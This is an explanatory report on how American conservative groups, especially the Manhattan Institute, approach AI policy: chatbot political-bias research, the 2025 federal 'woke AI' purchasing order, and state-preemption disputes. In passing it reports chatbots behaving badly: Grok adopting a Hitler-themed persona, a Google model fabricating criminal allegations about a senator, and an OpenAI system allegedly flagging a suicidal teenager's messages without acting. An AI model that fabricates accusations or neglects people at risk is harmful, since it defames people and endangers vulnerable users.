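# The Manhattan Institute among American conservative camps on AI policy

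## The Manhattan Institute and the main conservative camps

The Manhattan Institute is a free-market think tank in New York City that publishes the quarterly magazine City Journal. It became known for its work on policing, welfare and schools. Its best-known work on artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether chatbots such as ChatGPT have a left-leaning political bias. Other American conservatives have different concerns about AI. Some investors allied with the Republican Party want companies to build the technology as fast as they can, while many religious and populist conservatives fear for jobs, children and local communities. These disagreements have borne directly on federal policy since Republicans took the White House in January 2025.

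### The institute and its magazine

According to the Manhattan Institute's *Our Story*, the institute opened on February 25, 1977 (some histories give 1978) as the International Center for Economic Policy Studies. Its founders were Antony Fisher, a British businessman who had started the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs in London, and William J. Casey, who later ran the CIA under Ronald Reagan. The institute took its present name in 1981. William Hammett, an investment banker before he became the institute's president in 1980, set out to find free-market scholars, present their work attractively and defend it vigorously. Charles Murray's *Losing Ground* (1984) argued that open-ended welfare benefits encourage self-destructive behavior, and the institute still credits the book with paving the way for the federal welfare reform of 1996.

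City Journal followed in 1990 in response to what its founders saw as New York's decline. A year later it ran George Kelling's article on the subway, which applied his "broken windows" theory that small disorders left uncorrected invite worse ones. Rudy Giuliani's administration adopted that approach to policing later in the decade. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the institute set up a division to advise the New York police on counterterrorism. For most of its history, the institute has worked on cities and domestic policy, and technology is a fairly recent addition.

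Reihan Salam, the Manhattan Institute's fifth president, joined in 2019 from the magazine National Review, according to the institute's *Reihan Salam*. Donations fund the institute, which reported revenue of $25.9 million for 2025. Much of its support has come from the financial industry. The hedge-fund founder Paul Singer chaired its board for 17 years, until Betsy DeVos, education secretary in Donald Trump's first term, took over in May 2025.

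The Manhattan Institute now lists eight policy areas, two of which bear on AI. Under "Tech" it promises to champion "regulatory restraint, energy abundance" and a skilled workforce to keep the United States in the lead. Under "Culture" it offers alternatives to identity politics. The complaint about biased chatbots falls mostly under the culture work, as does the fellow who has done the most to bring that complaint into government.

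That fellow is Christopher Rufo, a writer and documentary filmmaker who became a contributing editor of City Journal in 2019. In April 2021 the Manhattan Institute (2021) announced his appointment as a senior fellow and head of a new initiative on critical race theory, a school of legal thought that treats racism as built into laws and institutions. City Journal's *Christopher F. Rufo* now also lists him as director of the Logos Initiative, and credits his research and activism with inspiring a presidential order and legislation in 15 states. He was already an experienced campaigner when he helped define "woke AI" for a presidential order in 2025.

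### Whose view is it?

The Manhattan Institute states in *Research Integrity* that it takes no institutional positions on public policy and that its scholars' conclusions are their own. It therefore has no official view on any AI bill, and senior fellows who argue for or against a law speak for themselves.

The rule has limits. According to the same statement, scholars develop their research agendas with the president and senior staff, so the institute helps choose the scholars and their subjects even if it leaves the conclusions to them. The institute's promise to champion regulatory restraint is also hard to read as neutral, though it commits nobody to a particular bill. The integrity statement describes the institute as an independent, nonpartisan research organization, but Salam's official biography calls it a "research and advocacy organization". It seems fair to expect the institute's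 authors to hold similar views, but not to treat what any one of them has written as the institute's position.

How well a text represents the institute's views depends on where it appeared. The reports and issue briefs that the institute publishes as research come closest to its considered view, though the conclusions still belong to the named author. City Journal prints argument and reporting, some of it by people who hold no post at the institute, and its writers can contradict one another. What fellows say on podcasts, on social media or to officials is weaker evidence still. These distinctions are easy to miss with Rufo, because he holds posts at both the institute and the magazine and works directly with politicians. His advice to the White House shows what he wanted, but it is weaker evidence of what his colleagues wanted.

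### The other camps

NonZero Newsletter traces the conservative quarrel over AI to an older tension between free-market enthusiasts and "Burkean" conservatives, who, like the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, value tradition and distrust rapid change. By its account, the split deepened during the 2024 campaign, when libertarian technology investors joined Trump's coalition and he came to depend more on Silicon Valley money. *Beyond Safetyism*, an essay in American Affairs, a journal sympathetic to the populist right, describes the result as a "shotgun marriage" between social conservatives, who prize stability and order, and technolibertarians, who prize dynamism and innovation without prior permission. In *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that any step toward one side's goals is a step away from the other's. That may be true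 of the two philosophies in their purest forms, but most of the organizations below mix them.

The tech right consists of technology investors and founders allied with the Republican Party, most of whom want fast AI development and few rules. Its best-known members are Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former chief AI adviser. Its influence comes from its money and political access. Some of its members are accelerationists, who believe AI should advance as fast as possible because delay does more harm than good.

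The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), founded in 1938, is Washington's senior free-market think tank. It supports private enterprise at home and American power abroad, and its natural supporters are the business-minded Republicans of the pre-Trump party. James Pethokoukis, who writes there on growth and technology, is one of its more prominent optimists about AI. Like the Manhattan Institute, AEI lets its scholars reach their own conclusions.

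Joseph Coors, Edwin Feulner and Paul Weyrich founded the Heritage Foundation in 1973 to get conservative policy papers to Congress in time to affect votes. Under Kevin Roberts, who became president in 2021, it moved from Reagan-era free-market conservatism toward Trump's populism and organized Project 2025, a detailed program for a second Trump term. Heritage has long expected its staff to take the same positions in public, so a Heritage paper represents the institution's position, unlike a Manhattan Institute paper.

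American Compass is the newest of the think tanks with a distinct economic doctrine. Oren Cass founded it in 2020, a few years after writing a book on work and wages as a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute. Cass argues that conservatives came to treat free markets as an end in themselves. He wants policy to promote good jobs, strong families and domestic industry, and considers tariffs and organized labor among the acceptable ways to do so. The group's followers are mainly younger Republican staff and politicians who share its doubts about free trade.

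National conservatives put nation, religion and family ahead of free markets and accept state power to protect them. They overlap with the populists, who are less doctrinal and have a stronger sense that a wealthy elite is exploiting ordinary people. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and now a podcast host, are the leading voices on AI. People disagree about who speaks for the voters behind them. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) covered Humans First, a group that claims to represent Trump's base, and quoted a source who said that nobody in it had any influence in the White House.

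Two smaller organizations also matter. Former officials of the first Trump administration founded the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) in 2021 to prepare for a second, in which several of its leaders took senior jobs. AFPI shares Trump's outlook, a mixture of deregulation and nationalism. The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) publishes research on marriage, fertility and child-rearing, much of it by the sociologist Brad Wilcox and his colleagues. Its work on technology focuses on the effects on children and the home.

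People move fairly freely among these institutions, so the camps are less separate than a list suggests. Cass left the Manhattan Institute and founded a group that rejects much of the institute's economics. Brian Anderson, City Journal's editor since 2007, was previously a research associate at AEI. Rufo is a former visiting fellow at Heritage, according to *Christopher Rufo*, his contributor page on The Daily Signal, a news site that Heritage started.

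### Two maps of the field

Luke Nicastro, a senior editor at The American Conservative and a former Congressional Research Service employee, drew one map in August 2026. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* divides the right into three:

- Skeptics come from the religious and populist right. They worry about displaced workers, the power of a small technology elite, and harm to families, and they favor measures such as limits on minors' use of chatbots. Nicastro names Hawley and Bannon here, and also two governors with more establishment reputations, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah.
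- Techno-optimists, including Andreessen and Sacks, expect cures for disease and rapid growth, and many see a race with China that the United States could lose by hesitating. This is the smallest camp and, in Nicastro's judgment, the one on the "commanding heights" of the Trump administration.
- The moderate middle takes in the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans. It is pro-business and wary of regulation, usually sides with the optimists, and makes cheap concessions, such as asking data centers to pay extra for their electricity. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas is the example.

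Nicastro treats the camps as broad tendencies and points out exceptions. For instance, Sacks supports selling advanced chips to China, while AEI, which is otherwise friendly to AI, opposes it. Skeptics and optimists are each divided over whether the government should take ownership stakes in AI companies.

The other map, *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), covers both parties and identifies six factions: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. Kate Gage is executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, the nonprofit sister of a fund that backs technology for progressive campaigns, so this is a view of the right from outside it. Only the Tech Right and the MAGA Populists are clearly conservative. The edition of November 6, 2026 added results from that week's midterm elections, which suggest that the two are in very different political positions. Andreessen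 and his business partner Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. Voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Gage describes the MAGA Populists as spending nothing through committees of their own and voting against data centers. The candidate results are weak evidence about AI, since Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. The ballot measures are better evidence, at least about data centers.

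The two maps conflict on one detail. Nicastro describes the Alliance for a Better Future as socially conservative and quotes one of its advisers comparing AI development to a runaway train, but Gage calls a group of the same name pro-AI and lists it as an ally of the Tech Right's network. One of them may have misclassified the group, or two groups may share the name.

Nicastro does not place the Manhattan Institute in any of his camps. Its stated technology policy puts it somewhere between his techno-optimists and his moderates. The moderates seem the better guess, given its roots in free-market economics and its donors in finance rather than Silicon Valley. But Nicastro also describes people in the middle as having little conviction or information, which hardly fits a think tank that has spent years on the politics of chatbots. A larger problem is that he sorts people by how quickly they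 want AI to develop and whom they expect it to hurt, not by their views on political bias, the institute's signature issue. Someone who thinks a chatbot is slanted could want it improved, regulated or left to market competition.

The Tech Right is the closest match to the institute's policies on Gage's map. But its core is investors and executives who fund campaigns, while the institute is a charity that may not back candidates. Gage's Pragmatists, who shape the text of bills and stay out of elections, resemble the institute more in method than in belief. Any single label would also have to cover authors whom the institute leaves free to disagree.

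### Three disputes

The institute has been most prominent in the dispute over political bias in large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, which are trained on text to produce text. Critics use the term "woke AI" for systems whose answers, they say, favor left-wing views on race, sex and identity. The 2025 order responded by requiring "ideological neutrality", which means that models the government buys must not favor a political doctrine unless asked to.

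In a separate debate, the camps disagree about who should regulate AI, and for whose benefit. Much of this debate is about preemption, which here means federal law overriding state AI laws. The camps rank the interests of companies, workers, parents and state governments differently.

The remaining dispute is whether advanced AI could escape human control. It centers on frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and on the prospect of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Those who fear the worst speak of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In *The AI Factions*, an earlier version of the guide, Gage gives "safety" four meanings: extinction risk to the AI Safety faction, bias and discrimination to AI Ethics, child protection to the MAGA camp, and, to the Tech Right, a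 disguise for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Two Republicans who both endorse "AI safety" may therefore mean different things, such as protecting teenagers who use chatbots or preventing human extinction.

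## How research on chatbot bias led to a federal purchasing rule

### Rozado's studies

David Rozado, an academic at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, wrote the Manhattan Institute's main reports on chatbot bias. "Danger in the Machine" came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched. Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political-orientation tests, and 14 of them classified its answers as left-leaning, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New Report Finds Bias in ChatGPT* (2023). He also retrained a model from the same family to give right-leaning answers, at a computing cost of $300.

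By January 2025, Rozado no longer trusted political orientation tests on their own. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), he explains that each test has its own calibration bias and forces a model to pick from fixed answers, which ordinary users rarely do. He adds that slant is more likely to show in long, open-ended text. He therefore kept the tests as one of four measures, which he applied to 20 conversational models of the kind the public uses, six base models (trained only to predict text, before companies teach them to follow instructions), and two experimental models tuned to be partisan, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT.

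One measure came from research on newspapers. From the Congressional Record for 2010–22, Rozado picked 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats used far more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favored, such as "balanced budget". Each model then wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 comments on each of 290 public figures. To compare vocabularies he used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of word frequencies match and grows as they differ. A model's score was

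JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

so a negative score means that the model writes more like a Democrat in Congress. All 20 conversational models scored below zero. Rozado checked the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets, where it correlated at 0.80 with outside ratings of the outlets' bias. That is good evidence that it detects slant, though he concedes that the Democrats' phrases may simply be more common in everyday English.

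For two more measures, Rozado had another AI model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, grade the same texts. It rated every conversational model's policy recommendations as predominantly left-leaning, and it rated these models' writing about left-of-center figures as generally warmer than their writing about right-of-center ones. This evidence seems weaker because the grader may have a slant, and some of the difference in warmth could reflect what the public figures had done. For the last measure, Rozado gave each model three political orientation tests, ten times each. Conversational models scored left of center on both economic and social questions, while base models scored near the middle.

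Rozado converted each result to a z-score (the distance from the average, divided by the standard deviation) to put the four measures on the same scale, and then averaged them. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b was the least biased, followed by xAI's Grok. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was sixth and OpenAI's GPT-4o was 17th, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash came last. Even the least biased models leaned moderately left. A z-score only compares a model with the others in the sample, so the ranking does not show how far any of them is from neutral. The evidence for a left lean comes from the separate measures, all of which found one in conversational models. Rozado adds that a different mix of methods might have changed the order.

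He is cautious about what causes the lean. Base models leaned left only slightly, so later training may amplify a lean already present in internet text. But base models often write incoherently, which could hide a lean that was there all along. He does not assume that companies introduced it on purpose.

Shortly after Trump took office, Rozado advised the new administration in City Journal. He called mandated neutrality "inherently fraught" because it has no universal definition, and noted that strict federal oversight would be a departure for a party that opposes regulatory overreach. He preferred laws requiring companies to disclose training methods, data sources and known biases, along with routine audits by independent, nonpartisan organizations. His institute report also suggested that governments set purchasing standards for transparency and bias mitigation, the recommendation closest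 to what Trump did six months later.

### Newer measurements

None of the models in Rozado's ranking is current. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied how users perceived the political slant of 24 models. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) includes the study's abstract. More than 10,000 Americans made about 180,000 assessments of answers on 30 political topics. Participants, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, users rated the answers as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

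The companies have responded with their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes an evaluation with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, scored on five kinds of bias. Anthropic released a study within weeks of it. According to freesystems in *AI's Political Architecture*, both companies presented their models as not ideologically biased. Both had an interest in that result because they were testing their own products.

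Two outside tests from 2026 still found political leanings. Danish researchers asked models from several leading families, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, to take positions on statements from candidate questionnaires. They concluded that chatbots are biased and unfit to give political advice (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026), though their test resembles the orientation tests that Rozado distrusts. The Washington Post asked popular chatbots controversial political questions and found that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered both left- and right-leaning ones (Hindi, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, 2026). Gemini had been at the bottom of Rozado's ranking. The methods differ too much to prove that Gemini has improved, but a uniform left lean now looks less certain than it did in early 2025.

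Rozado has since moved on to a different kind of bias, and for a January 2026 report he had models choose between two people for promotions, layoffs and similar outcomes. The Manhattan Institute's *New Report* (2026) describes a slight preference for women when the outcome was favorable and, in most models, no significant ethnic bias. Being listed first helped a candidate considerably more than being a woman did. A model that writes left-leaning text may still treat applicants of different races about equally.

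### From a question to a contract clause

According to Rufo's account in City Journal, the policy began several weeks before the order, when Sacks asked him how to define "woke AI" and what principles would keep the government from buying it. Rufo then worked with Sacks and other officials on the definition. The order's definition covers the distortion of facts about race or sex, the manipulation of racial or sexual representation, discrimination, and the use of concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. Rufo quotes it with approval but does not say which words were his.

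He also does not mention Rozado. The order cites no study and relies on three anecdotes about chatbots. Sacks had complained of biased AI before Trump took office. Rozado's measurements supported the complaint better than anecdotes could, and they may have influenced the people involved, but the public record does not show that they led to the rule.

Trump signed the order on July 23, 2025. As printed in the Federal Register under the title *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), it requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles:

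- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must not manipulate answers in favor of "dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

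Vendors can meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing information such as the system prompt, which contains a company's standing instructions to its model. If a vendor breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to write guidance, and the office took 141. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to collect an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of tests that pair prompts on political topics. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing procedures. National security systems are exempt, and the guidance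 lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Developers commonly produce much of the required paperwork anyway. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny.

Some agencies wrote tougher terms. The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) forbids default answers that promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. Contractors must test for bias and correct it at their own expense. If they don't do this within a set period, the department can withhold payment, suspend features or end the contract. For now, the department has left out the contracts under which outside organizations run its national laboratories.

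The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use, proposed strict terms and then relaxed them. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), copied both principles and named DEI, but omitted the exception for judgments that users request or can see. A revised draft drew more than 75 comments over the summer. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that a contractors' coalition said its members could not generally "guarantee model neutrality" because many resell or operate models that other companies built, and that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

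GSA issued its clause at the end of September. It dropped the ban on partisan judgments, as Will (2026) noted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and now requires only "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government may still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. The clause caps a contractor's costs for removing a model after termination at 25% of the order concerned. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives October 19 as the effective date. Fifteen months after Trump's order, the clause still requires something close to truth-seeking, but it relies mostly on the government's own tests for neutrality.

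The government broke publicly with Anthropic, a large AI developer, in early 2026, reportedly over military uses of the company's models rather than political bias. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* mentions the break as background to the March draft.

### The Founding Fathers case

The order's leading example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. This was Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 depicted the Founding Fathers as black women and produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. *AI Transparency*, a brief for AFPI (Burtell and Mahmood, 2026), reports that Google apologized and replaced the model within three weeks.

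Suppose a user wanted to know what the Founding Fathers looked like. Gemini's multiracial picture fails the truth-seeking principle because they were white men. It also fails the neutrality principle if, as the order puts it, Google had trained the model to put diversity ahead of accuracy, because the user had not asked for that and could not see it. If Google had published the instruction, it could have argued that it met the neutrality principle, but the picture would still have been false. If the user had asked for a multiracial cast for a school play, the same image would have broken neither principle.

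A request for a picture of "a doctor" is harder because no single answer is correct. Truth-seeking gives little guidance, and the model must still draw someone of some race and sex. The order does not specify whether the model should mirror the medical workforce, vary the result or do something else. The order's best-known example is also at the edge of what it covers, because the order defines an LLM as a model that produces natural-language responses, and Vought's guidance extends to image tools only where practicable.

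Even opponents of the administration dislike what Gemini did. Tech Policy Press' *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* calls it a bad intervention, but points to a health-care model in which a correction for racial bias helped hospitals deliver more effective care. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, fears that the order will push developers to abandon such corrections and leave models less accurate. The order does not forbid them, but a cautious vendor might drop any work that an official could mistake for DEI.

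### Can a model have values and be neutral?

Rufo argues in City Journal that "the choice of values is inevitable" because every company builds some set of values into its models, openly or not. Yet he also praises an order that demands neutrality. These positions are compatible if neutrality is one of the values a developer may choose. A civil servant, for example, can have political opinions and still follow a rule against volunteering them at work. On this reading, a neutral model has values such as honesty and even-handedness, and the rule covers what it does when nobody has asked for a point of view. The Department of Energy's clause fits this reading well because it focuses on default answers.

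Someone still has to decide what counts as ideology. The concepts the order lists all come from the left. Some, such as unconscious bias, are also subjects of empirical research, and a model that had to avoid them could hardly answer a question about hiring discrimination truthfully. Vought's guidance repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which makes it more even-handed, at least in wording. Rufo moves away from neutrality by adding that models should be aligned with America's national interests, a political value that neither principle contains.

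His main example also fits the order badly. Rufo criticizes Anthropic for publishing a "constitution", a statement of the values it trains into its Claude models, that draws on the United Nations' declaration of human rights and, he says, on critical race theory. He concludes that Anthropic has "what many consider the most left-wing-biased AI". But disclosing a model's specifications is one way the order lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgments. Rufo also doesn't measure Claude's answers, and the institute's own ranking, published six months earlier, placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the less biased models. Newer Claude models could have behaved differently, but he would need to show that they did.

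Rozado's objection that perfect neutrality is unattainable seems right, but models can still become more neutral. Westwood and his colleagues got answers that users saw as more neutral simply by instructing the models. A contract, however, needs a standard that both sides can check. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the requirement "unworkable" technically and contractually, as Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

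Another worry is that companies will censor themselves to please whoever is in power. Rozado anticipated this worry in January 2025, when he suggested that AI labs might "instinctively self-correct" and that Meta had perhaps suspended its fact-checking for the same reason. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that a test for ideological content could become code for refusing to work with vendors whose content officials dislike. GSA's March draft would have let the government keep its test methods secret, which would have given companies good reason to stay well away from anything that might fail.

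Defenders can reply that the rule applies only to what the government buys. The order advises hesitation about regulating models in the private marketplace, and a company that objects can decline the contract. This is a good answer to the charge that Washington is dictating what all chatbots may say. It is less convincing if the order works as Rufo expects, because he thinks federal contracts are large enough to "profoundly influence" the whole industry. A developer could instead give the government a specially configured version and leave its public chatbot unchanged, which would disappoint Rufo and reassure his critics. Developers are more likely to do this if maintaining two versions is cheap.

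### Shared complaint, different remedies

Rozado noted in City Journal that Elon Musk, Andreessen and Sacks had all voiced concern about political bias in AI before Trump's second term. A purchasing rule appeals to the tech right because it leaves private products alone. Sacks has also used the complaint about bias to argue against AI laws in Democratic states. Musk promised to make his own chatbot, Grok, "politically neutral", but it went on to adopt a Hitler-themed persona, which freesystems blames on hasty changes.

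AFPI wants disclosure from private companies as well as federal vendors. Burtell and Mahmood ask Congress to make the largest developers publish the values and behavior they train for. Frontier developers would also have to release safety plans, the results of bias and safety tests, and reports of serious incidents. Employees who reported violations would have legal protection. Companies, not the government, would set "the ideological dial", but customers could see the setting and go elsewhere. The proposal would apply more widely than the 2025 order but require less neutrality, and it is closer than the order to Rozado's advice.

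AFPI's brief collects other people's research and reports no tests of its own, although Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics* presents the left lean as AFPI's finding. The brief's main statistic is that 23 of 24 models leaned left across 11 orientation tests, and the one exception had been tuned to lean right. That result comes from a 2024 paper by Rozado, so AFPI and the Manhattan Institute are not independent sources on this point. Rozado later judged this kind of test inadequate on its own.

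Some of AFPI's other examples are weaker. A Google model invented criminal allegations against Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, but chatbots fabricate things about many people, so this case alone can't show whether the model was biased or just unreliable. The brief also treats an online reply by OpenAI's Sam Altman, who thanked a critic of Trump's tariffs for a "feature request", as evidence that executives deliberately bias their models. Altman may well have been joking. The sections on child safety have more concrete evidence, including a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of a suicidal teenager's messages for self-harm and did nothing more.

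## Who should regulate AI, and whom the rules should protect

The woke AI order covers only what the federal government buys. Most rules for everyone else come from the states, because Congress has not passed a general AI law. Since 2025, Republicans have argued over whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI and, if so, what it should offer in place of state rules.

### From a moratorium to a "floor"

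House Republicans first tried to preempt state AI laws in 2025, when they put a ten-year moratorium on them into their budget bill. In a letter to Senate leaders that May, Alliance for the Future (2025), an accelerationist advocacy group, argued that the provision would pause new laws aimed at AI while states kept enforcing older, technology-neutral ones. But the moratorium offered no federal rules in place of the state laws it blocked, and the Senate struck it 99 to 1 in July. Republican leaders later tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but failed.

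Trump then acted on his own, issuing an order on December 11, 2025. Only Congress can override state laws broadly, so the order relied on pressure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Other agencies were supposed to help, but by June only the Justice Department had met its deadline (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026).

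The task force's first success came in Colorado, whose 2024 law made companies responsible for preventing discrimination by automated systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. The state agreed to pause enforcement, and in May, before any court had ruled on whether the law was valid, it replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on notices. Elsewhere the order seems to have deterred few legislators. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump signed the order.

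In January 2026, 43 organizations wrote to Congress to support a temporary federal override. The letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), argues that a patchwork of state rules raises prices and hurts startups more than large firms, which can afford the compliance costs. The signatories include free-market groups such as the R Street Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, state think tanks, and technology trade associations.

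The White House published its own framework for legislation on March 20. According to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*, it would bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. States would keep their consumer-protection and fraud laws, their zoning powers over data centers, and laws protecting children. Hickok notes that the child-protection exception may cover only general laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, and leave state laws written specifically about AI and children open to challenge.

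In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried a compromise. Their draft of the Great American AI Act would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but not from regulating how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". In July the two sponsors took out the part on advanced models and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act. This bill would block new state duties on developers in only three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in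 California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets.

None of this had become law when Democrats won the midterms. They will control both chambers from January, according to Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Trahan now proposes "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. Trump can still veto whatever passes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees room for a light-touch compromise, but he works for the libertarian Cato Institute, which would favor one. A long stalemate looks at least as likely, and it would leave AI regulation to the states.

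### One light standard, or rules for each industry

Accelerationists want a single federal standard with few requirements for developers. Andreessen's firm sent Congress a proposal with nine policy pillars shortly after Trump's December order. Sacks has called for getting "a lot of red tape out of the way" so that the United States becomes the easiest place to build AI infrastructure. Accelerationists fear that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies while China catches up. As evidence of the problem, Sacks cites 1,200 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2026.

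That number is misleading, as Hayden (2026) shows in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for IFS, because many bills never become law. Hayden examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025 and found that only 33 of them, in 12 states, placed specific rules on companies that develop or deploy AI. Many of the others paid for training and research or dealt with the government's own use of AI. The correction is fair, but it doesn't refute the coalition letter's better argument that a few states can set the standard for the whole country. A developer that wants to sell in California has to follow California's law, even if no other state has one.

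Bronwyn Howell, who writes for AEI, is less concerned with developers. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026), Howell argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't do it alone. A medical regulator might then oversee diagnostic tools and a banking regulator lending models, largely under laws they already enforce. This approach is attractive because these regulators know their industries and would not need a new agency to explain AI to them.

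A sector-based approach is hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots. A teenager who confides in one is not a patient or a bank customer, so it is unclear which regulator would be responsible. The approach also leaves open whether federal law should preempt state AI laws, because states already regulate insurance and license doctors, and could keep a good deal of power over AI that way.

### Children and families

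In the Heritage paper *Technology and the Human Person*, Swanson and Richards (2026) call the threats to children the "most worrisome" part of AI. They want age-appropriate limits and more power for parents. But they write that a patchwork of "conflicting and ill-considered" state laws would destroy America's competitive edge, and they warn against regulating first and asking questions later. They support building new data centers because, they argue, progress in AI will stop without them, though they ask whether local opposition reflects rising prices or fear of AI itself.

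The paper carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect Heritage's views. This matters because Heritage has also joined a coalition with a different emphasis, the Alliance for a Better Future, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). The Alliance's chief executive, Janet Kelly, accuses technology companies of trying to eliminate state protections and win "regulatory and legal amnesty". Swanson and Richards aim more to describe the landscape than to propose laws, so they leave open what should happen when a national standard would weaken a state's child-safety law, a question Heritage will have to answer if Congress ever votes on such a standard.

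The Alliance is almost certainly the socially conservative group that Nicastro described, and Gage's label of "pro-AI" looks like a mistake. The group called itself both "pro-innovation" and "pro-family" at its launch in March, which may explain the confusion. Its members include IFS and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and it planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 pushing for tougher rules. But it does not oppose the administration on everything. Kelly told The Daily Signal that the White House framework was "an excellent start" on children's safety. Gage reports that the Alliance spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates, all of whom lost.

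The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) has been more consistent in defending the states. In *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025), it joined several dozen child-safety groups in asking Trump not to sign the December order. Its main reason is the harm chatbots may do to young people, including several suicides that families have blamed on them. It wants companies to be legally liable for such harm. IFS does not reject preemption altogether, and Hayden prefers a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would set national rules but let states protect children and consumers more strongly. That is close to the floor Trahan now proposes, so IFS may find the next Congress easier to work with than the last.

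A federal floor would preserve much of the variation that a national standard is supposed to end, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Blackburn has tried to appeal to both sides by combining limited preemption with online-safety rules for children, age verification, and protection against unauthorized digital copies of performers. IAPP's *A View from DC* notes that reports of the deal left out her other AI priority, preventing the censorship of conservative views. That is also the Manhattan Institute's signature issue, and it was apparently not essential to the deal.

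### Workers, industry and state powers

American Compass would add workers to the people whom the rules should protect. Cass's doctrine implies that faster growth alone would not justify AI that takes away people's good jobs. A modest requirement that employers report layoffs caused by AI would suit the group's outlook. American Compass also has a direct tie to the family groups, because its own Brad Littlejohn chairs the Alliance's policy council, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*.

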